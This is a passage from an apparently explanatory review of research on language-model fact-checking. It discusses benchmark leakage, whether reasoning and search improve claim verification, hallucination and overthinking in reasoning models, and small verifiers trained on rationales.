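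A program that picked out the matching summary and copied its rating would therefore have been right about 98% of the time. GPT-4o was right only 86% of the time and o1 87%. Some of the shortfall came from PolitiFact's harshest rating, "Pants on Fire". Even the best system, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, gave that rating to only 64% of the claims PolitiFact had rated that way. The smallest Llama model reached a macro F1 of only 0.38, even with the ratings in its prompt. The task evidently wasn't trivial, but it mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant summary and follow it.

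This also explains why the reasoning models lost their advantage once they had the summaries. PolitiFact's staff had already weighed the evidence, so there was little left to infer. The condition doesn't test whether reasoning helps a model that has raw evidence and no ruling. Testing that would require giving the model the documents PolitiFact relied on. Deleting the rating from each summary wouldn't be enough, because the rest of the text, which GPT-3.5 wrote, also reflects PolitiFact's conclusion.

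The search results have a similar weakness, since 46% of the answers from GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Finding the existing fact-check is the right approach when someone asks a chatbot about an old rumour, but it won't help with a claim that nobody has checked yet. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure this kind of advantage. They used AVeriTeC, a benchmark of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, and removed evidence from fact-checking sites. A model then scored 78.2% with evidence published by the date of the claim and 84.4% with all the remaining evidence. They attribute about half of the gap to hindsight and the rest to the date limit leaving the model with fewer documents. The gap was negligible on a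 second benchmark, of claims about numbers, where little of the evidence was published after the claim. Later information therefore inflates scores somewhat even after the fact-checkers' rulings are removed.

Models can also judge claims from memory. Lu and Setiawan asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge claims with no evidence, then replaced the names in each claim with placeholders. The share of true claims it accepted fell from 42% to 13%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and it called nearly everything false. Some of the drop in accepted true claims was probably due to placeholders making claims harder to check. But a model trained before the events accepted more of the true claims once the names were replaced, which suggests that the Qwen model had recognised stories whose outcome it knew.

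### What the ratings add to the difficulty

Some of the distinctions DeVerna and colleagues asked models to make are matters of judgment rather than fact. They defined a "False" claim as inaccurate, and a "Pants on Fire" claim as inaccurate and ridiculous. PolitiFact gave "False" to a post saying that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's land. It gave "Pants on Fire" to the claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". Someone who knew all the facts about both claims still couldn't be sure which one PolitiFact would find more ridiculous. The line between "Mostly true" and "Half true" similarly depends on how much the missing context matters.

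Neither longer reasoning nor better knowledge of the subject can recover an editor's past decision, but the summaries stated it. So the low scores without evidence understate how well the models could tell true claims from false ones, and the jump to 0.9 overstates what ordinary evidence would add. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3, a much older model, got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the only labels were true and false.

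### Newer models, with and without good evidence

The models in the PolitiFact test date from early 2025 or before. Only one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had both reasoning and search, and it cited no web pages when given the claim alone. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about what reasoning and search achieve together.

Evidence still makes a large difference to newer models. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that two Llama models were 14 to 22 points more accurate on four benchmarks when given evidence chosen by human annotators instead of documents found by a simple word-matching search. They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on samples from two of the benchmarks, AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck (social-media posts about climate science), changing only the evidence.

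| Evidence for Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Word-matching search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Search with a second round if needed | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is the bottleneck, even for one of the strongest models of its time. The table fits that conclusion less well than it first appears to. With the evidence annotators chose, the model judged only four more claims correctly on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck, than it did with no evidence. Most of the 49-point gap on AVeriTeC arises because poor search results lowered the accuracy of a model that was usually right without them. The model may well have memorized many of these claims, which fact-checkers had published years earlier.

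Usmanova and colleagues also argue that the gap can't be due to reasoning ability, because the model was the same throughout. But they never varied the reasoning, and a model that reasoned more carefully might have filtered out the irrelevant search results.

Two other experiments did vary the reasoning. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a fact-checker built around Qwen3-4B, a small model with a thinking mode. The model plans web searches, summarises each article, combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing, and gives a verdict. The search excluded anything published after the claim, which should keep out the original fact-check. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, accuracy was 54% with thinking off at every stage and 75% with it on.

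Without any evidence, the same model scored 52% on the full set of 500 claims from which the sample came. Search alone therefore seems to have added almost nothing, while search and thinking together added more than 20 points. If evidence were all that mattered, the system should have done much better with thinking off. With thinking on at just one stage, it scored between 59% and 61%, so the benefit seems to build up across the stages.

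This result calls for caution because, with 100 claims, the true gain from thinking could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 34 points. Putta and colleagues also designed the system with thinking on, and turning it off left the model below the roughly 61% it could have scored by calling every claim "refuted". An ordinary model with its own prompts might have done better. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored only 67% in the same system, which Putta and colleagues attribute to prompts tailored to Qwen.

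In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning and search together. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 4,361 successful fact-checks by a larger search model, with GPT-5.1 reviewing and correcting the steps. They then used reinforcement learning on harder claims, mainly rewarding correct verdicts. The untrained and trained models had the same tools, which blocked fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

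| Benchmark | In training? | No search | Search, untrained | Search, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Yes | 48.0 | 57.8 | 75.4 |
| SciFact | Yes | 52.7 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| QuanTemp++ (numbers) | Yes | 35.5 | 49.9 | 86.9 |
| ClaimPlus (recent news) | No | 33.8 | 55.0 | 65.6 |
| Climate-FEVER | No | 43.9 | 42.3 | 47.2 |
| HealthFC | No | 40.5 | 30.0 | 57.3 |
| Average | | 42.4 | 50.6 | 70.4 |

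Access to search raised the average by 8 points, and training with the same tools raised it by another 20. Imitation accounted for about 7 of those 20 points and reinforcement learning for about 13. The trained model used the tools about nine times per claim, compared with about twice for the untrained model, so training probably raised $p$ as well as $a$ in the formula above. That makes it hard to treat evidence and reasoning as rival explanations, because the model's own searches partly determine what evidence it gets.

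The gain averaged 25 points on the benchmarks used in training and 14 on the others. Some of that difference probably comes from learning how each benchmark uses its labels, not from better judgement. The F1 score for the label "conflicting evidence" rose from 31 to 76 (out of 100) on QuanTemp++ but fell from 36 to 29 on ClaimPlus, which the model had not trained on.

Finding the evidence does not guarantee the right verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 34 claims that its system had wrongly labelled "not enough information" and found that the system had complete evidence for 33 of them.

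### Why reasoning might add little even with the evidence

Older research suggests that written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps only with certain kinds of tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with it and 56.1 without it.

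Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

They then looked for the source of the benefit by separating planning from execution. For a mathematics problem, a model first wrote a short program as its plan. It then answered immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed the program to a computer to run. Having a plan explained little of the improvement. Working through the steps explained most of it, and running the program on a computer usually did better still. On this account, chain of thought mainly helps a model keep track of intermediate results, so it adds little when a claim can be checked without them.

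Even then, though, results were mixed on verbal tasks with several steps. Chain of thought clearly helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, whose questions need splitting into parts, and 6 of the 14 on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. It gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, where answers combine several facts.

The study also predates most reasoning models. It compared prompts, and Sprague and colleagues suggested that models trained more heavily for chain of thought might extend the benefit beyond mathematics. Later results partly support this. Putta and colleagues' 21-point gain came from checking real-world claims, few of which require much calculation, and thinking helped models recall facts in Qiu and colleagues' closed-book test. But the PolitiFact results look more like the earlier pattern, with small gains where models had to rely on memory.

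Grounded verification lies between recall and inference. The model is given all the information it needs, as in a mathematics problem, so better reasoning can help. But much of the work is finding the right sentence and reading it carefully. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed 24,100 explanations that GPT-4o-mini had written for claims from nine of the LLM-AggreFact datasets. Most of the checks took evidence directly from the document, and few required combining sentences or working with numbers. Another model might have described the same checks differently.

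A benchmark like that can understate the benefit of reasoning. If one claim in ten needs several steps, and reasoning raises accuracy on those claims by 20 points, the overall score rises by only 2 points. Seo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When the prompt included worked examples, the distilled models kept their clearest lead on CoverBench, not on the LLM-AggreFact datasets.

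## The case that reasoning adds errors of its own

Any sentence in a chain of thought can be false, and later steps may rely on it. Suppose a model is checking the claim that a café's decaf contains less caffeine than its green tea. If it first writes that green tea contains no caffeine, it can reason correctly from there and still reach the wrong verdict. A direct answer can also be wrong, but it has no written intermediate steps to introduce this kind of error.

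Longer chains give a model more chances to add a false premise. If each step has a 2% chance of adding one, a 40-step chain avoids them all only $0.98^{40} \approx 45\%$ of the time. But reasoning models also recheck their work, and a model that repaired four out of five of its false premises would end with none about 85% of the time. The net effect therefore depends largely on whether models remove errors as fast as they add them.

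A model can make errors by inventing a fact it needs, or by reaching the right verdict and then reasoning further to a wrong one. Most of the evidence on invented facts comes from tests in which models answer questions from memory.

### Training recipes and factual recall

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions. They grouped the reasoning models by training recipe: supervised training on long chains of thought followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or distillation alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the ordinary model, then the reasoning model.

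| Recipe | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
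| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation only | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distillation only | R1-distilled Llama 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation only | R1-distilled Llama 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

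All four models with both stages improved on both tests. Each distilled model's average score across the two tests fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points, although three of the ten individual scores rose.

The pattern is striking, but it doesn't prove that the recipe caused it. Yao and colleagues compared models that other developers had released, and they acknowledge that the groups also differ in training data and in many other ways. The Qwen3-32B row compares one model with thinking on and off, so it measures the effect of writing out the steps, not the effect of the training. Some of the lost accuracy also has little to do with facts. When asked for a line of dialogue from a television series, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation until it ran out of space, and never gave an answer.

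Loops like this appeared in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. A distilled Qwen model looped in 9.7% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA. More rarely, a model's final answer contradicted its own reasoning. One distilled model correctly settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group, then answered "Fred Hager". Neither fault accounts for most of the errors.

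Distillation also made models' consistency a poorer guide to their accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and treated the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model that gives the same answer eight times out of ten should be right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.11 to 0.13 for the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B, but shrank from 0.15 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. The gap matters to anyone who uses agreement between repeated runs to decide which claims a person should check. Yao and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty inside the models, but nine of the ten published numbers are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, so that experiment adds little evidence.

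Seo and colleagues also tested two of these distilled models on grounded verification. The distilled Llama 70B scored 3.6 points higher than its starting model on that test, but 5 points lower on SimpleQA. Training on R1's solutions, most of them in mathematics and code, may weaken a model's memory for obscure facts while improving how it works through a document. If so, the distilled model would be a better choice than its starting model for grounded verification, but not for closed-book verification.

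### Longer thinking and more guesses

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested what happens when reasoning models think for longer. They gave 14 models questions from three benchmarks, without documents or search, and varied the length of the reasoning through each model's effort setting or token budget. For open models without such a setting, they added "Wait" each time the model would have stopped reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only when sure.

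Accuracy barely changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting and got about the same number of questions right. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their token budget rose from 256 to 1,024, but mainly because the smaller budget had cut their reasoning short.

Wrong answers often became more common when models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini, 9 for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini and a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen gave fewer wrong answers with longer reasoning, but around 90% of that reduction came from declining to answer rather than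 answering correctly.

So longer thinking mainly made the models more willing to answer. In a fact-checker, the same shift would turn "not enough information" into firm verdicts, many of them wrong. Qiu and colleagues found a similar shift in closed-book verification, where thinking made the Qwen3 models answer "uncertain" less often.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a kind of confirmation bias as the explanation. In one case gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a scientific society honoured a researcher. It first wrote "maybe in 2005", which was wrong, then claimed to remember a list of the society's fellows, and then wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the same year. Zhao and colleagues also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the high-effort reasoning was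 more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer typically appeared after more text.

They also give a theoretical reason why more thinking can't supply a missing fact. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, $M$ the trained model and $Y$ its output. If the model consults nothing else, then however long it thinks,

$$I(A; Y) \le I(A; M)$$

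Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The output can't contain more information about the birthday than the model does. A model that answers at once may fall well below this limit, so thinking may help it recover facts it has learned. Zhao and colleagues note that models can do better with thinking on than off, and that the gains level off only as thinking gets longer. A document or search result that adds new information raises the limit.

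Some current reasoning models seldom guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly. The firm's leaderboard shows a rate of 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

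Reasoning training therefore doesn't inevitably lead to frequent guessing. But a low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest rates at 8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model at 79% accuracy, doesn't. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest is wrong on only 6% of all questions, but it's far less useful than one that answers 80% correctly, guesses on half of the rest and is wrong on 10%.

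### Answers that thinking corrects and answers it spoils

Average scores don't show how often reasoning makes answers worse, because gains and losses cancel out. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking off and on, and compared the answers question by question. The last column below gives the share of correct answers with thinking off that became wrong with thinking on.

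| Parameters | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Accuracy, off → on | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.32% | 5.38% | 24.7% → 31.6% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 12.15% | 5.83% | 39.8% → 46.1% | 15% |
| 8 billion | 11.74% | 7.50% | 52.2% → 56.4% | 14% |
| 14 billion | 10.45% | 6.75% | 59.1% → 62.8% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 10.22% | 6.27% | 61.2% → 65.1% | 10% |

Thinking changed 12.32% of the smallest model's answers from wrong to right and 5.38% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 7 points. But the model lost more than a fifth of the answers it had gotten right without thinking. Larger models lost a smaller share of their correct answers but also gained less overall, about 4 points for the three largest.

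The clearest sign that reasoning can introduce errors is that the same model sometimes answers a question correctly with thinking off and incorrectly with thinking on. For example, a Qwen3 model with thinking off correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Many of the other answers that changed from right to wrong came after phrases like "But wait" and "I'm getting confused".

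Some of these reversals are probably chance. The models chose their words partly at random, so they would sometimes change their answers even if asked twice in the same mode. If a model had a 50% chance of answering certain questions correctly in each mode, a quarter of them would count as spoiled and a quarter as corrected, even if thinking had no effect. A second run with thinking off would have shown how many reversals to expect by chance. The net gains are more reliable because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel out.

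### Invented steps when the facts are supplied

A model can also invent things when everything it needs is in the prompt. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests this with small artificial worlds whose exact state a program can compute. In the gridworlds, a model reads a description of rooms that may contain objects, fires, floods and locked doors. Perceptual questions are about what is there, and causal questions cover what will happen, such as which squares will still be passable after the water spreads. The table shows error rates with thinking off and then on.

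| Model | Gridworld, perceptual | Gridworld, causal | Gridworld, all questions | Chess, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% | 7.2% → 7.7% | 39.7% → 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% | 5.9% → 6.4% | 33.3% → 24.7% |

In the gridworlds, thinking made both models slightly better at reading the current state and worse at predicting what would follow. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long simulation gives a model more opportunities to make up intermediate states. In chess, where the causal questions are about the position after one or two further moves, thinking slightly reduced causal errors, from 49% to 44% for Sonnet and from 50% to 48% for Opus. This suggests that made-up intermediate states are not the whole explanation.

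Thinking also helped with long records of command-line sessions, the most realistic of the three settings. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the maximum thinking level, and GPT-5.5's rose from 86.4% to 94.9% when it used reasoning. But without thinking, models had only 256 tokens for their whole answer, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

Some questions in the command-line test had no answer in the record, and the right response was to say so. A fact-checker must do the same when its documents don't settle a claim. GPT-5.5 did worse on these questions at three of its four reasoning settings than with no reasoning. It did best at the fourth, "high", so reasoning did not consistently hurt.

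### Reasoning away from the right verdict

In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) define "reasoning drift" as a failure in which a model abandons an accurate line of reasoning because it misinterprets varied information, often when a claim has several parts. They studied it using QuanTemp, a benchmark of real claims about numbers and dates that fact-checkers had labelled true, false or conflicting.

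One claim was that Kenyans abroad sent home a record of over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence gave that figure, and another gave a record of 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and returned "conflicting" instead of "true".

To estimate how common drift is, Chungkham and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for it in the reasoning on 100 claims. Two people then checked the labels and found that 69% were right. After their corrections, about 34% of the claims showed drift. That figure probably includes some ordinary misreadings, since in the remittances example the published reasoning never states the right verdict before giving the wrong one. The study's main models were also ordinary ones prompted to reason step by step, and their answers were not compared with answers given directly, without reasoning.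 The study therefore shows that written reasoning often fails on such claims, but not that a model would have done better without it.

Their remedy was to write several chains of thought and pick the best:

1. The model writes ten chains of thought for a claim, each ending in a verdict.
2. A small second model gives each chain a score. It had learned to do this from chains written for QuanTemp's training claims, each marked by whether its verdict matched the fact-checkers'.
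3. The system returns the verdict from the chain with the highest score.

A version that uses less compute estimates from the first model's internal state whether a claim is complicated, and writes extra chains only if it is. This version ran 1.8 times as fast. The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Most common verdict of ten | 46.2 | 45.1 |
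| Highest-scoring chain of ten | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Same, for complicated claims only | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Llama gained 9.1 points with the version that uses less compute. (The "18.8%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, not in points.) Taking the most common verdict hardly helped, since a model can repeat one mistake many times. For a claim about the Republican Party's 1956 platform, nine out of ten chains returned "conflicting", and the scoring model picked the one that returned "true".

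Random guessing among three labels would include the right one at least once in ten tries 98% of the time, so the last row doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to drift. The scoring model may have learned which verdicts are common in QuanTemp as well as which reasoning is sound. When it chose among GPT-4o-mini's chains for every claim, F1 for false claims rose from 63 to 75, but F1 for true claims fell from 41 to 26. Some of the skill did transfer, because Llama also gained about 6 points on 200 claims from another benchmark. Splitting claims into sub-questions first, which should help if reasoning works by dividing a problem into parts, lowered Llama's score from 53.2 to 51.8. Chungkham and colleagues attribute the drop to sub-questions about side issues.

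In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models abandon right answers. They interrupted each chain of thought after every line and made the model answer immediately. They counted a case as "harmful overthinking" if the model gave the right answer at any of these points but finished with a wrong one. Most of their tests involved images, but they also ran two text-only benchmarks, GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and AIME 2025.

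| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The accuracy in the third column isn't achievable in practice, because only someone with the answer key knows when to stop. The gap between that column and full reasoning is, by definition, the overthinking rate. Qwen3 also wrote about 125 lines per GPQA question, so it had many chances to land briefly on the right option by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, whereas overthinking in their image tests was about twice as common in questions without options. That is a fair reply, but it wouldn't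 rule out luck in a fact-checking test with two labels, where any wavering between them would count as having reached the right one.

Even with this harm, full reasoning scored 19 to 33 points higher than no reasoning in these four tests. In the image tests, stopping the reasoning early, once the answer had stayed the same for five lines, lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised the overthinking rate from 10.1% to 18.4%. The model more often went wrong by misreading the picture again or drawing a conclusion that its own reasoning didn't support than by making calculation errors, which were seldom the cause.

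### From answering questions to judging claims

Most of these experiments asked models to produce an answer, whereas a fact-checker is given a claim and only has to accept or reject it. Recognising a fact is usually easier than recalling it. A model that couldn't name the country that administers Christmas Island might still accept the claim that Australia administers it.

The results on recall should apply best to closed-book verification, which draws on the same memory. A model whose reasoning changes its answer from Australia, which is correct, to the United Kingdom would probably also reject the true claim. The net effect of thinking also looks similar. It corrected more answers than it spoiled in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' test, and it helped the same family of models find false details in Qiu and colleagues' test of closed-book verification.

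*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests closed-book verification directly on about 20,000 Chinese claims, roughly half of them false. It compares 16 ordinary models with three reasoning models and reports separate results for claims that appeared after each model's training data ended. On those newer claims, DeepSeek-V3 was right 72.2% of the time when it answered directly and 76.4% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was right 73.4% of the time. Step-by-step prompting therefore helped V3, and with it V3 did better than R1, which has reasoning training. V3 also led R1 by 2 to 3 points on older claims and when the prompt included examples.

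Guo and colleagues then had people check 22,000 explanations that 11 of the models had written for their verdicts. The annotators found flaws in 4,891 of them. The most common flaw was fabrication, which appeared in 1,703. For example, a model confirmed a false rumour that a butcher in Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. It cited a police report and a local government statement, neither of which existed. For newer claims, fabrication made up more than 40% of the flaws in the explanations of R1 and QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model.

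That 40% is a share of flawed explanations, not of all the claims R1 checked. Several ordinary models, including GPT-4o, also fabricated evidence often. Because the models were explaining their decisions, an invented police report may have justified a wrong verdict without causing it. Even so, readers are more likely to believe a verdict that comes with a detailed explanation and official sources. On claims that had previously caused errors, rewording the claims as questions cut GPT-4o's fabrication rate to 14%, which suggests that the models were partly going along with whatever the claim asserted.

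Step-by-step prompting also widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in 12 of the 16 ordinary models, including V3, although average accuracy went up.

Less of this carries over to grounded verification. The document supplies the facts, so a model has less need to guess, and Zhao and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply. But reasoning models can still take unnecessary steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on questions supplied with the documents needed to answer them. People compared each model's steps with those the question required. The most persistent fault was consulting irrelevant documents before or after finding the necessary facts. This was most common on HotpotQA, where the supplied text includes distracting paragraphs, though the final answers there were still mostly right. The study didn't test ordinary models, so it can't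 show whether they do this less.

Chungkham and colleagues used real claims with retrieved evidence, so their results apply directly to fact-checking, but they did not compare reasoning with direct answers. In their survey, Yu and colleagues also found no matched comparison that proves a trade-off between reasoning and factual accuracy.

### Training that rewards factual reasoning

Ordinary reasoning training rewards a correct final answer even when the reasoning contains false statements. *KnowRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that also rewards factual accuracy in the reasoning, which is one possible remedy.

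Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead built a comparison between thinking and not thinking into the training. DeepSeek's training, described earlier, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question, all of which include reasoning. If reasoning tends to ruin the answer to some question, every attempt in the group suffers alike, and nothing in the scores reveals that a direct answer would have done better. Their method, MARGO, puts six attempts with thinking and two without into each group. Leaving aside the final scaling, the advantage of an attempt with thinking becomes

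$$A = (R - \mu_T) + (1-\alpha)(\mu_T - \mu_N)$$

where $R$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ are the average rewards with and without thinking, and $\alpha$ is the share of attempts that use thinking, here 0.75. Suppose that a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, that three of the six attempts with thinking are correct, and that both direct answers are. Then $\mu_T = 0$ and $\mu_N = 1$. A correct attempt with thinking gets an advantage of 0.75 instead of 1, and a wrong one gets −1.25 instead of −1. The model therefore learns more strongly to avoid the reasoning that led it astray, and both direct answers get a positive score.

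The table shows average accuracy over six sets of factual questions, all with thinking on except in the first row.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, no extra training | 20.29% | 25.72% |
| Thinking on, no extra training | 22.81% | 27.59% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions | 23.31% | 27.92% |
| MARGO | 25.49% | 29.57% |

Compared with thinking without extra training, MARGO added 2.7 points to the smaller model and 2.0 to the larger one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data added half a point or less. On three of the benchmarks, the smaller model also got fewer questions wrong that it had answered correctly without thinking, and its mathematics scores did not fall. The gains depended on the choice of training questions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had selected questions on which thinking clearly helped or hurt. When they trained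 the smaller model on random questions instead, its average was 22.85%, almost the same as before the training.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not test MARGO on claim verification. MARGO should be fairly easy to adapt, because a labelled verdict can serve as the reward and the model can already produce a verdict with thinking on or off.

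## Small verifiers trained to write a rationale

Distilled reasoning models learn to reason mainly from mathematics and code. A developer who only needs a fact-checker can instead train a small model on fact-checking itself. A large model explains its verdicts on documents and claims, and the small model learns from these rationales. If the small model improves, writing a rationale may be helping it reach the verdict, or training on rationales may have made it better at reading the documents, even when it checks a claim without writing a rationale.

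A verifier that answers directly produces a word or so per claim, while one that explains itself may produce a paragraph, which takes more compute. It therefore matters whether the benefit comes from training on rationales or from writing them when checking a claim. Telling these apart requires three versions of a model: one trained on rationales that writes them, the same model answering directly, and one trained only on verdicts.

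### ThinknCheck

Rao and colleagues report the largest gain from rationales. They trained ThinknCheck, a 1-billion-parameter verifier, on short rationales from GPT-4o-mini, and a second model on only the verdicts for the same 24,100 examples. Both models started from a compressed 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 1B and were trained with the same settings. The examples came from LLM-AggreFact's development set, which is separate from its test set. Rao and colleagues left out the 21% of cases in which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, and held back a fifth of the rest for development. They read 100 of the rationales and found them accurate. They chose not to use DeepSeek-R1 because its reasoning was too long.

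| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|
| No training, direct answer | 55.7% |
| No training, prompted chain of thought | 51.4% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.5% |
| Trained on rationales and verdicts (ThinknCheck) | 78.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.6% |
| Reinforcement learning after training on rationales | 74.2% |

Asking the untrained model to reason step by step made it worse, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that small models write fluent but illogical chains of thought. Training on rationales raised the score by 22.4 points, compared with 1.8 points for training on verdicts alone.

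ThinknCheck also scored slightly higher than MiniCheck-7B, which has seven times as many parameters and scores 77.4%. That comparison favours ThinknCheck, because it trained on the same collection of datasets that the test uses, while MiniCheck's developers avoided even adjusting its decision threshold on the development data. Training on these datasets' human labels may also explain how ThinknCheck outscored its teacher, GPT-4o-mini, which scores 74.0% on the test. It can't explain the gap between ThinknCheck and its twin, which trained on the same labels.

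Reinforcement learning worked poorly. The reward was a small bonus for the right format and a larger one for the right verdict. Unsupported claims counted about 3.7 times as much as supported ones, so that always answering "yes" would earn nothing on average. Even so, the model drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's phrases. The run that reached 74.2% seems to have started from a version only 400 steps into rationale training, so its score doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have made the finished ThinknCheck worse. Rao and colleagues also trained only briefly and tried only this simple reward.

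Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's answers into ten equal groups by rationale length and found that the middle groups were the most accurate. With very short rationales, the model accepted claims too readily, often because the wording matched. With very long ones, it rejected too many. Length may not be the cause, because harder claims tend to need longer explanations.

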